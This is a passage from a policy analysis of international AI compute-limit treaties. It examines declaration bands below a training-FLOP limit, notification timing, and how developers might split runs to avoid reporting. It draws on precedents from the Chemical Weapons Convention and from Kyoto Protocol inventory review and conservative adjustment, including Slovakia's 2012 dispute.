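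An emergency change could take effect partway through a training run, since Erben and colleagues estimate that a full run usually takes two to six months. If the director lowered the limit to 5×10^23 when the example run had reached 6×10^23, the draft's rule for runs found above the limit would apply. The developer would have to stop and could resume only with the technical body's approval. The treaty should also require the developer to keep the run's checkpoints, so that training can continue if the Council rejects the change. By contrast, either state can block a permanent change by refusing to agree, which could leave an outdated limit in force.

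### The drafts that start at 10^25

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) both place the band between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the lower tier of both proposals as licensing. For *A Narrow Path*, they list licences for developers or users and an authority's approval before training.

Aguirre's own text sets milder requirements for runs in the band. Developers would register runs that they expect to exceed 10^25 and report the totals, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof. The need for permission comes from the hardware rules, under which a tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second, about 1,000 H100 chips, would need regular permission from a remote authority to continue computing. A cluster just below that size would take about 290 days to reach 10^25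 at 40% utilisation, so most developers in the band would probably need permission anyway.

Aguirre also proposes strict liability for harm caused by the most advanced systems, with an exemption for models below another threshold, which could be no higher than 10^26. The exemption would give developers a reason to stay in the lower half of the band. The same numbers may cover more runs than they appear to, because Aguirre counts a teacher model's training compute toward the student's total.

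An international agency could lower Aguirre's limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could give strong safety guarantees. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal by Miotti and Wasil, would have the signatories discuss changes to the threshold at least once a year.

### How wide the band must be

All three bands span a factor of 100. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a run declared at 5×10^23 may have reached 10^24, so allowing for measurement error alone would require declarations only from 5×10^23 upward. The nuclear test protocol used a fairly narrow band, with inspection rights starting at 35 kt and a limit of 150 kt.

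The table shows how far down the band would have to reach for other purposes.

| Reason for the band | Declaration needed from | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True total up to 30% above the reported figure | 7.7×10^23 | 1.3 |
| Estimates wrong by a factor of two | 5×10^23 | 2 |
| One advance as large as the transformer | 1.4×10^23 | 7.2 |
| Dispute over a teacher's training and its synthetic data | 1.2×10^23 | 8.1 |
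| Four years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year | 1.2×10^22 | 81 |

The fourth row comes from the earlier example, where the run's total was 9.6×10^23 or 7.8×10^24, depending on whether it included the teacher's compute. The third and fifth rows use estimates of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. The other is that the operations needed have fallen by a factor of three each year on average.

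If it falls by a factor of g each year, a band of width W covers

T = log W / log g

years of progress. With g = 3, a band of width 2 covers less than eight months and one of width 100 covers 4.2 years. An ability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would therefore still require a declared run four years from now. If restrictions on research slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the wider band would last about 11 years.

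Scher and colleagues intend the band partly to help the technical body decide when to move the thresholds. They expect some progress despite the research ban they propose, and want the body to track it by monitoring and testing models trained in the band.

A declaration band spanning a factor of about ten below the limit therefore seems wide enough for checking compliance, while a factor of 100 would also help inspectors notice when algorithms improve. Developers could have lighter duties in the lower part of the wider band, because inspectors can follow algorithmic progress by knowing a model's total compute and testing its abilities, without approving every run in person.

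### Sixteen chips for a week

The lower threshold also creates a counting problem. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 FLOP partly because hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They calculate that reaching it would take about a week on 16 H100 chips, the largest group that the draft allows outside monitored facilities.

The figure is correct for chips running at their full 16-bit speed, since 16 chips at 989 trillion operations per second each perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. No real run achieves that speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which gives the same result and which they call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the chips would need 18 days. Utilisation usually falls between 20% and 60%, so the time could range from 6 days (8-bit at 60%) to 37 days (16-bit at 20%).

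Suppose an inspector learns that someone trained a model on 16 H100s for two weeks. The total could be from 3.8×10^21 to 2.3×10^22 FLOP, so the inspector cannot tell whether the owner should have declared the run. Nobody was monitoring these chips, so the owner's records may be the only evidence.

The draft also uses different units for runs and clusters. For a run, it counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. For a cluster, it uses 16-bit speed or a measure weighted by bit length, and neither rises when a chip can perform more operations at lower precision. A newer chip that matches the H100's 16-bit speed but runs four times as fast in 4-bit would still count as one H100. Sixteen of these chips could perform 10^22 operations in under four days at half their peak 4-bit speed.

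Scher and colleagues consider it somewhat impractical to use undeclared chips to reach the main limit, because 16 H100s would need two years. But on the same assumptions, the same 16 chips would reach the separate post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days.

### Declaring before the run starts

If developers had to report a run only after it passed the lower threshold, the reports would come too late. On 2,048 H100s, the example run passes 10^22 less than three and a half hours after it starts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation would reach 10^24 in seven hours.

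The EU's two-week period for notification starts as soon as the provider knows that a model will reach 10^25. The European Commission reasons that providers can know this before training because they must allocate computing resources in advance. Notification may be due as soon as the provider can foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model and may fine the provider. The duties then apply from when the model met the legal condition, not from the Commission's decision.

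Erben and colleagues examine when a developer can be said to know how much compute a training run will use. They identify six points, starting with infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, when the total is still very uncertain. Small trial runs 2 to 6 weeks before training give better estimates. They recommend that the developer give notice when it commits the chips, a few days to two weeks before training starts. By then it can state the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the number format, the likely failure rate, and the shortest and longest durations it has planned for.

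This choice makes sense for the EU, but the notice would come too late for a treaty that requires approval. Under the EU rule, a provider that commits its chips three days before training starts and takes the full two weeks to notify would do so on the eleventh day of training. The example run would then have less than three days left. A treaty could require a provisional notice after the trial runs and a final one when the developer commits the chips, and forbid training until inspectors have had a fixed time to respond.

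The planned durations are especially useful near a limit. If the developer of the example run plans for 12 to 14.5 days at the expected speed, the run will use 8.4×10^23 to 1.02×10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could approve the run on condition that the developer stops it before 10^24 FLOP, even if it hasn't used all its data.

Continuous training has no single moment when the developer commits the chips to a run. Here, Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider give notice when it commits to a training regime that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period. The treaty would have to set that period, since almost any continuous training will eventually pass any threshold.

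### Runs that outgrow their declaration

Suppose a developer plans a run of 9×10^21 FLOP, which needs no report, and finds partway through that the model needs 20% more training. The new total of 1.08×10^22 would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a report before the run starts, so the developer can no longer file on time. In the EU, a provider that underestimated its total could still notify the Commission later. The treaty should let the developer stop at 10^22, report the run and continue if inspectors approve.

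A run can also exceed its declared compute while staying within the band. If inspectors approved 5×10^23 and the developer now expects 7×10^23, the run is still below the limit but 40% larger than the one they approved. The draft requires an estimate of the total, but its training article does not specify how far the run may exceed that estimate.

The developer can detect the problem early by updating its forecast. If it has used C operations on d of D planned tokens, and the rest of the run goes like the first part, the final total will be

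F = C × D/d.

Suppose the example run has processed 4 trillion of its 8 trillion tokens, but repeated steps have raised the compute used from 4.8×10^23 to 5.02×10^23. The forecast is 1.004×10^24, just over the limit. If no more steps need repeating, the total will be 9.82×10^23. The developer can continue the run but should warn inspectors that it may have to end early.

A treaty could require a new declaration whenever the forecast exceeds the declared total by 5% or exceeds the limit. Developers might respond by declaring 9.9×10^23 for every run, however small. Such declarations would be of little use to inspectors, and the unused allowance could help conceal other training. Developers should therefore also declare the actual total after each run and explain any large difference from the forecast.

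### Chemical declaration thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses declaration thresholds for chemicals that have both lawful and military uses. The closest parallel to a compute band is in its Verification Annex, in the rules for Schedule 1, the most dangerous group, which includes sarin. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine without declaring them. Larger amounts, up to 10 kilograms a year, require a facility that the state has approved and declared and that international inspectors can visit. Only one special small-scale facility in each country may make more, and no country may hold more than a tonne in all.

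This band also spans a factor of 100. It applies to a facility's yearly total, so a laboratory can't avoid a declaration by making the chemical in small batches.

For less dangerous chemicals, the convention sets separate thresholds for declaration and routine inspection.

| Chemicals | Declaration above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
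| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Several details of the Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration rules would suit a compute treaty. A plant site must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next one, so one year below the threshold does not end the duty. States declare planned Schedule 2 activities before the year begins and must report any additional activity at least five days before that activity starts. For Schedule 3, they report production in broad ranges, such as 30 to 200 tonnes. A developer could similarly declare a run as between 5×10^23 and 10^24 FLOP without disclosing the exact total.

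The chemical rules are a better precedent for the lower threshold than for the limit itself. Few laboratories need nearly 10 kilograms of a nerve agent, but many developers would want to train just under a treaty's compute limit.

### Cost, secrecy and splitting

Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million. At that rate, a run at the lower threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^22 operations, costs about $7,000. Sending inspectors from two countries could easily cost more than that. In the other two drafts, the band starts at runs that cost $7 million, so the cost of supervision matters much less. A treaty with a limit of 10^24 could follow the chemical rules and require a simple declaration from 10^22, with inspection and approval only from 10^23, where a run costs about $70,000.

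A declaration band would burden honest developers but might miss dishonest ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Those 100 chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in three days. Inspectors cannot expect to find every small site from outside, so enforcing the lower threshold depends on tracking chips from the factory.

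A more serious objection is that verification could leak sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Their draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but an inspector can remember a training method after reading the code. The technical body would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China, the two countries whose companies compete most directly. Aguirre's version could work from chip readings, without direct access to models or data. That protects secrets better, but it can't show whether a developer used a forbidden technique. Giving inspectors full access to code and data only for runs above 10^23 would at least expose fewer projects.

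Developers may also keep runs just below the lower threshold to avoid the paperwork, which is a strong argument for a wide band. The practice does little harm there, because a run of 9.9×10^21 FLOP uses only about a hundredth of the compute the limit allows. If the band started at 5×10^23, runs would cluster just below that figure, and an error slightly larger than a factor of two, or a dispute over synthetic data, could put an undeclared run over the limit.

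Splitting a training run is more dangerous than stopping it early. If each stage counts as a separate run, a developer could train one model in a hundred stages of 9.9×10^21 FLOP each, or 9.9×10^23 in total, without reporting any of them. This would take about two years on 16 H100s. A hundred owners with 16 chips each could do the same amount of training in a week by each training a copy of one published model on a different subject, then combining the results. Their hardware would cost about $50 million at the draft's price of $500,000 for 16 chips.

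The draft forbids parties from splitting a cluster to avoid monitoring, but this would not cover a hundred separate owners, because they would not have split anything. The twelve-month total suggested for modifications would therefore also work for the declaration threshold, provided it included training by others under a common plan. Each owner would then have to declare its part, even though no single part reaches 10^22.

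## Expert review and conservative adjustment of greenhouse gas inventories

Even a developer that declares every run may report a doubtful figure or lose the records behind it. The Kyoto Protocol, a treaty adopted in 1997 to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised states, had a procedure for this problem. No state can measure emissions from every source, so each one estimated its own total. When part of an estimate was missing or unsound, foreign experts could replace it with a figure that was unlikely to favour the state.

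### The steps of a review

A state's limit for 2008 to 2012 depended on its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The state could therefore gain by overstating its base-year emissions, which raised its limit, or by understating its emissions in any later year.

States reported their estimates in a yearly inventory. Most entries multiply an amount of activity by an emission factor, for example litres of petrol by the carbon dioxide from each litre. The state had to keep the data behind each entry and let reviewers see them. The protocol's parties set the timetable for the review in decisions of November 2005, which the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, published:

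1. A team of experts from several countries examines the inventory. For Slovakia's 2010 review, the UNFCCC report lists agriculture experts from Chile and Egypt and waste experts from Australia and Mongolia.
2. Within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, the team sends the state a list of problems and marks those that would need an adjustment.
3. The state has six weeks to answer, and may send revised estimates if the team asks for them.
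4. If a problem remains, the team calculates an adjustment under Article 5.2 of the protocol and sends the state a draft report within eight weeks.
5. The state has four weeks to accept or reject the adjustment.
6. If the state rejects it, the dispute goes to the Compliance Committee, whose enforcement branch decides.

The first five steps can take 43 weeks. A compute treaty would need shorter deadlines, because the example run lasts only two weeks and its chips are then used for other work.

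Reviewers could adjust a figure only if it was incomplete or departed from methods the parties had agreed on in advance. They could not replace a sound figure just because they preferred their own. A state that did not explain a figure well enough also risked an adjustment, since reviewers could not tell whether it had followed the agreed methods.

### How reviewers built a replacement figure

Reviewers replaced as little of the estimate as they could. If only the emission factor was wrong, they kept the state's activity data. They then went down a list of five methods and used the first one they had the data for. The table lists the methods, each with a possible counterpart for a training run.

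| Order | Method | Greenhouse gas example | Possible compute counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard formula with default values | Fuel burned times a default factor | 6PD |
| 2 | Extrapolation from other years | Landfill emissions continue their earlier trend | Utilisation in the developer's earlier runs on the same chips |
| 3 | Extrapolation using a related quantity | Emissions grow with population | Utilisation follows metered power |
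| 4 | Correlation with another entry | Methane from burning fuel, worked out from carbon dioxide | Post-training compute, worked out from pre-training |
| 5 | Average of similar countries | Waste per person in comparable countries | Average utilisation of similar developers |

Extrapolation became the first method to try if the state had a consistent series of estimates with at most two years missing. Reviewers preferred the state's own data unless those data had caused the problem.

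The result of this step, M, was a neutral estimate. Reviewers then multiplied it by a conservativeness factor, CF:

M × CF = adjusted estimate.

The factor depended on how uncertain that type of figure normally was, and on the year.

| Estimated uncertainty | Assigned value | Factor for emissions in the base year | Factor for emissions in a later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
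| Over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

For carbon that forests and soils absorb, the two columns change places, because a state gains by overstating absorption in later years.

The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given ratio as too low by it. The decision gives no formula, but

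CF = (1 + u)^0.344

reproduces all the later-year factors, where u is the assigned uncertainty. The exponent is 0.674 divided by 1.96, the distances in standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 75th percentile and to the edge of its 95% range. With u = 0.4, the factor is 1.12. The base-year factors are the reciprocals.

A 75th percentile is only mildly cautious, because the true emissions still have a one in four chance of exceeding the adjusted figure. Anti-doping laboratories require much more certainty when they set their guard bands.

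Suppose a state has a million dairy cows and reports 80,000 tonnes of methane a year, assuming without good evidence that each cow produces 80 kilograms. If the standard figure is 100 kilograms, reviewers keep the number of cows but use 100 kilograms instead of 80. They then multiply by 1.12, the conservative adjustment factor for methane from cattle digestion in later years, which gives 112 kilograms per cow and an adjusted total of 112,000 tonnes.

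For the same mistake in the base year, the factor is 0.89, which gives 89 kilograms per cow and 89,000 tonnes in total, more than the 80,000 the state reported. Reviewers would keep the reported figure, because an adjustment may not move a figure in the state's favour. The state would then have a low figure for the base year and a high one for the later year, although it made the same error in both.

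Base-year adjustments became permanent once they had been used to set a state's allowance. A state could undo an adjustment to a later year by submitting a better estimate that reviewers accepted, at the latest with its inventory for 2012.

### When adjustments cost a state its trading rights

Under Article 17 of the protocol, states with emission limits could trade parts of their allowances, but they first had to meet eligibility requirements, including having a reliable inventory (UNFCCC 2008). According to the UNFCCC decision on reporting, a state failed the inventory requirement if adjustments raised its total for any single year by more than 7%, or if the yearly percentages added up to more than 20%. Adjustments of 5% in each of the five years would therefore make a state ineligible because they add up to 25%, even though each is below 7%.

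Two further tests concerned individual sources. A state failed if it left out a source responsible for at least 7% of its emissions. It also failed if, three years in a row, reviewers had to adjust an important source responsible for at least 2% of its emissions. The second test did not apply if the state had sought help before 2008 and was receiving it.

Under these tests, a state with poor records could lose its trading rights even if its adjusted total was well within its allowance.

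### Slovakia's fourteen adjustments

Slovakia's dispute, for example, was over small amounts. After a visit in August 2011, reviewers recommended 14 adjustments to its figures for 2008 and 2009. According to the UNFCCC's *Decision on a Disagreement Whether to Apply Adjustments to Inventories* (2012), these would have raised the 2008 total by 396,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, from 48.20 to 48.59 million. The 2009 total would have risen by about 350,000 tonnes, from 43.39 to 43.74 million. Each increase was 0.8%, so together they would have counted for 1.6 toward the cumulative limit of 20.

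Nine adjustments concerned road transport. Slovakia had calculated these emissions with the COPERT IV computer model but had not explained the input values. The reviewers therefore could not check the results, though they had not shown them to be wrong. At a hearing in July 2012, Slovakia supplied the explanation, two invited experts accepted it, and the enforcement branch dropped all nine adjustments.

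The other five adjustments concerned industrial gases used in foam, fire extinguishers, aerosols and solvents. Slovakia had reported that these emissions did not occur. The reviewers thought this unlikely, because such products are common in most developed countries and Slovakia's neighbours had reported emissions from them. Slovakia replied that the adjustments ignored its national circumstances, but accepted them at the hearing after the experts said it would have to explain those circumstances adequately.

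The experts called the amounts insignificant and said Slovakia could have avoided the dispute by answering the reviewers' questions properly. The branch settled the dispute on 14 July, less than ten weeks after the report arrived. The same review had raised wider questions about Slovakia's system for compiling inventories, and these took longer to resolve. The branch adopted its final decision on them in August, according to UNFCCC (2012), and the UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Questions of Implementation* (2013) followed the next July.

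Adjustments remained in the rules for Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020 (UNFCCC, 2017). Under the Paris Agreement, which now governs most climate reporting, reviewers may identify problems and recommend improvements, but they may not substitute their own figure for a state's. They also may not judge whether the state's climate target is adequate, and their review must be non-punitive. States choose their own targets under Paris, so there is less need to police the figures. A compute treaty with a common limit would be closer to Kyoto, but its drafters should expect resistance to a power that states left out of the Paris Agreement.

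### A missing utilisation log

Suppose the developer of the example run can prove that it used 2,048 H100 chips for 13.7 days but has lost its utilisation logs. Reviewers following Kyoto's order of methods would first turn to 6PD, which does not need utilisation. If they could not confirm the parameter and token counts either, they would have to choose a value for U.

The usual utilisation range for language models, 20% to 60%, is 40% plus or minus half of that figure. This falls in the third row of Kyoto's table, where the factor is 1.12, so the adjusted utilisation is 40% × 1.12 = 44.8%. With U rounded to 45%, the estimated total is 1.08×10^24 FLOP. The true total of 9.6×10^23 FLOP was within the limit, but the estimate is 8% over it.

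Nearly any adjustment would put the run over the limit, because its estimated compute is below the limit by a factor of only 1.04. The factor of 1.02 in the first row would keep the run lawful, at 9.8×10^23, but the next factor, 1.06, would make it unlawful. To use the first row, reviewers would have to know utilisation to within 10%. The developer's earlier runs might show this, for example if they all achieved between 36% and 44% utilisation on the same chips. Developers near a limit therefore have good reason to let inspectors measure an ordinary run before the result is needed.

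Adjusting the estimate is harder when the number format is unknown. Erben and colleagues advise assuming the smallest format when two programs share a chip. If reviewers extended this advice to the example run and assumed 8-bit numbers, the estimate would double to 2.16×10^24 at 45% utilisation. Every factor in the Kyoto table is well below two, so before doubling the estimate, reviewers should look for direct evidence of the format in the training code or a saved checkpoint.

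Several cautious assumptions can together make an estimate far more cautious than anyone intended. If an estimate is the product of two terms with equal, independent errors, and reviewers set each term at its 75th percentile, the estimate is at about its 83rd percentile. With four such terms, it is at the 91st. Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol largely avoid this by replacing only the faulty part of an estimate or, if several parts are faulty, by applying one factor to the whole. Reviewers under a compute treaty should do the same.

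A case like Slovakia's industrial gases could also arise with training compute. Suppose the developer declares that it generated no synthetic data, but similar developers typically use 5% of their training compute for this. Reviewers who assigned the developer the same share would raise its total to 1.008×10^24 and infer a breach entirely from what other companies do. For Slovakia, the same kind of inference changed the emissions total by only a fraction of a percent. The inference would justify asking the developer for records, but it is a poor basis for finding a breach.

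The cautious value for compute is sometimes the low one, as it was for emissions in Kyoto's base year. Under the EU's one-third test for modified models, overstating the original model's compute would give the modifier more room. If the example model's total were uncertain by 40%, Kyoto's factor of 0.89 would reduce it to 8.5×10^23, putting the modifier's limit at a third of that, or 2.8×10^23. The EU's fallback value of about 3.3×10^22 is far stricter. Kyoto's method would be fairer to a modifier who has some evidence, but it needs a neutral estimate to start from, which the fallback does not.

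### A ledger and an accusation

Rough adjustments were tolerable under Kyoto because each state had a five-year allowance. If reviewers added too much in one year, the state could emit less in another, buy allowances or submit a better estimate. Suppose a treaty gave each developer 5×10^24 FLOP to use over five years. Setting U at 45% would then overcount the example run by 1.2×10^23 FLOP. This would inconvenience the developer, but it could train a little less later or recover the difference with better evidence.

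Under a limit on single training runs, a developer cannot make up for a forbidden run this year with a small run next year. A conservative adjustment like those used for greenhouse gas inventories would therefore amount to an accusation if it put a run over the limit. That accusation would rest on a rule about missing evidence, without evidence that the developer had exceeded the limit.

Conservative adjustments therefore suit the parts of a compute treaty that work like accounts, such as a twelve-month total for modifications or the running total that accompanies a saved checkpoint. They also suit a declaration threshold, where a high estimate only means that the developer has to report. For the limit itself, an adjusted total above 10^24 should lead to a measurement, such as a supervised repeat of part of the run. The developer could store the model unused until the result was known.

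Disputes are difficult to resolve when the developer can no longer repeat anything because the checkpoints are gone. If the treaty required proof of a breach, developers would have a reason to destroy records. Conservative adjustment only partly prevents this. A developer whose true utilisation was 55% used 1.32×10^24 FLOP, but an assumed utilisation of 45% would put the run 8% over the limit instead of 32%. Reviewers could assume 60%, the top of the usual range, but they would then count an honest developer's run as 1.44×10^24 FLOP.

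It would be better to make missing records a separate offence, as Kyoto did with its eligibility tests, and to require the developer to delete the model. A developer that had exceeded the limit would lose what it gained by doing so, while one that had not would lose a run costing around $700,000 at the rental prices assumed earlier, without being accused of exceeding the limit. Deletion would be much less effective if copies of the weights had already left the developer's control.

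Kyoto's cumulative test would also be useful for states. If reviewers had to raise a state's declared compute by more than 7% in one year, or by percentages adding up to more than 20 over five years, the state could lose the right to rely on its developers' own measurements, and inspectors would then measure its larger runs. This would put pressure on governments to improve record-keeping without requiring proof that a particular run was unlawful.

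### Who settles the number

The three systems divide the work of counting, checking and deciding differently.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Draft by Scher and colleagues | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count | State | State, before the run | Provider |
| Review | Experts from several countries | Technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | European Commission |
| Decision in a dispute | Enforcement branch | Executive Council | European Commission, subject to the EU courts |
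| Time to answer | Six weeks, then four on the draft report | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to explain | Provider can respond to a draft before a rejection |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any state may raise a concern about another. If the other state's explanation is unsatisfactory, the state that raised the concern can take the matter to the Executive Council, which may ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The Council then decides whether there was a violation. It can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

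The Council's consensus rule is the weak point, because in a dispute over an American run, the United States would probably have to agree to a finding against itself. The technical body could calculate that the run reached 1.08×10^24 FLOP, but its figure would not be binding.

A deadlock could be dangerous because the draft also lets states take "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI development. These include cyber operations and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines so that states would wait for a ruling before acting. The draft requires "credible evidence" for such actions, and the treaty should specify that an adjusted total alone does not qualify.

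The EU's procedure starts from the opposite presumption. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but according to the European Commission, the provider must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and give it access to the file. The provider's duties continue until the Commission informs it that the argument has been accepted. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change or turn out to have been wrong.

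The EU procedure lets a provider challenge the consequences of its compute count, whereas Kyoto's let a state challenge the emissions count itself. A prohibition on training above a compute threshold needs a procedure like Kyoto's, because a developer cannot escape the limit by showing that its model is weak. The EU's rights to see the file and receive reasons would still be worth copying. Kyoto's reviewers had a similar duty to report the original figure, the adjusted figure, their assumptions and how the state could correct the problem.

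A compute treaty would probably work best if a technical panel determined the compute figure and a political council decided only the consequences. The panel should include experts from states other than the accuser and the accused, and none of its members should have worked on the original inspection. In Slovakia's dispute, one of the two experts who advised the enforcement branch had belonged to the team that proposed the adjustments. When the branch later assessed Slovakia's plan to improve its system, it took advice from an expert who had not been on the review teams, according to the UNFCCC record.

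The United States and China may refuse to show training records to experts from other countries. Kyoto's reviewers had to protect confidential data even after they left the team, but figures on fuel and cattle are much less valuable than training code. The panel could often manage without the code. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would update a register of their larger chip clusters at least every 90 days, which would give the panel the number and type of chips. The panel would then need the run's duration and the chip-counter readings, which reveal much less than the code about how the developer trained the model.
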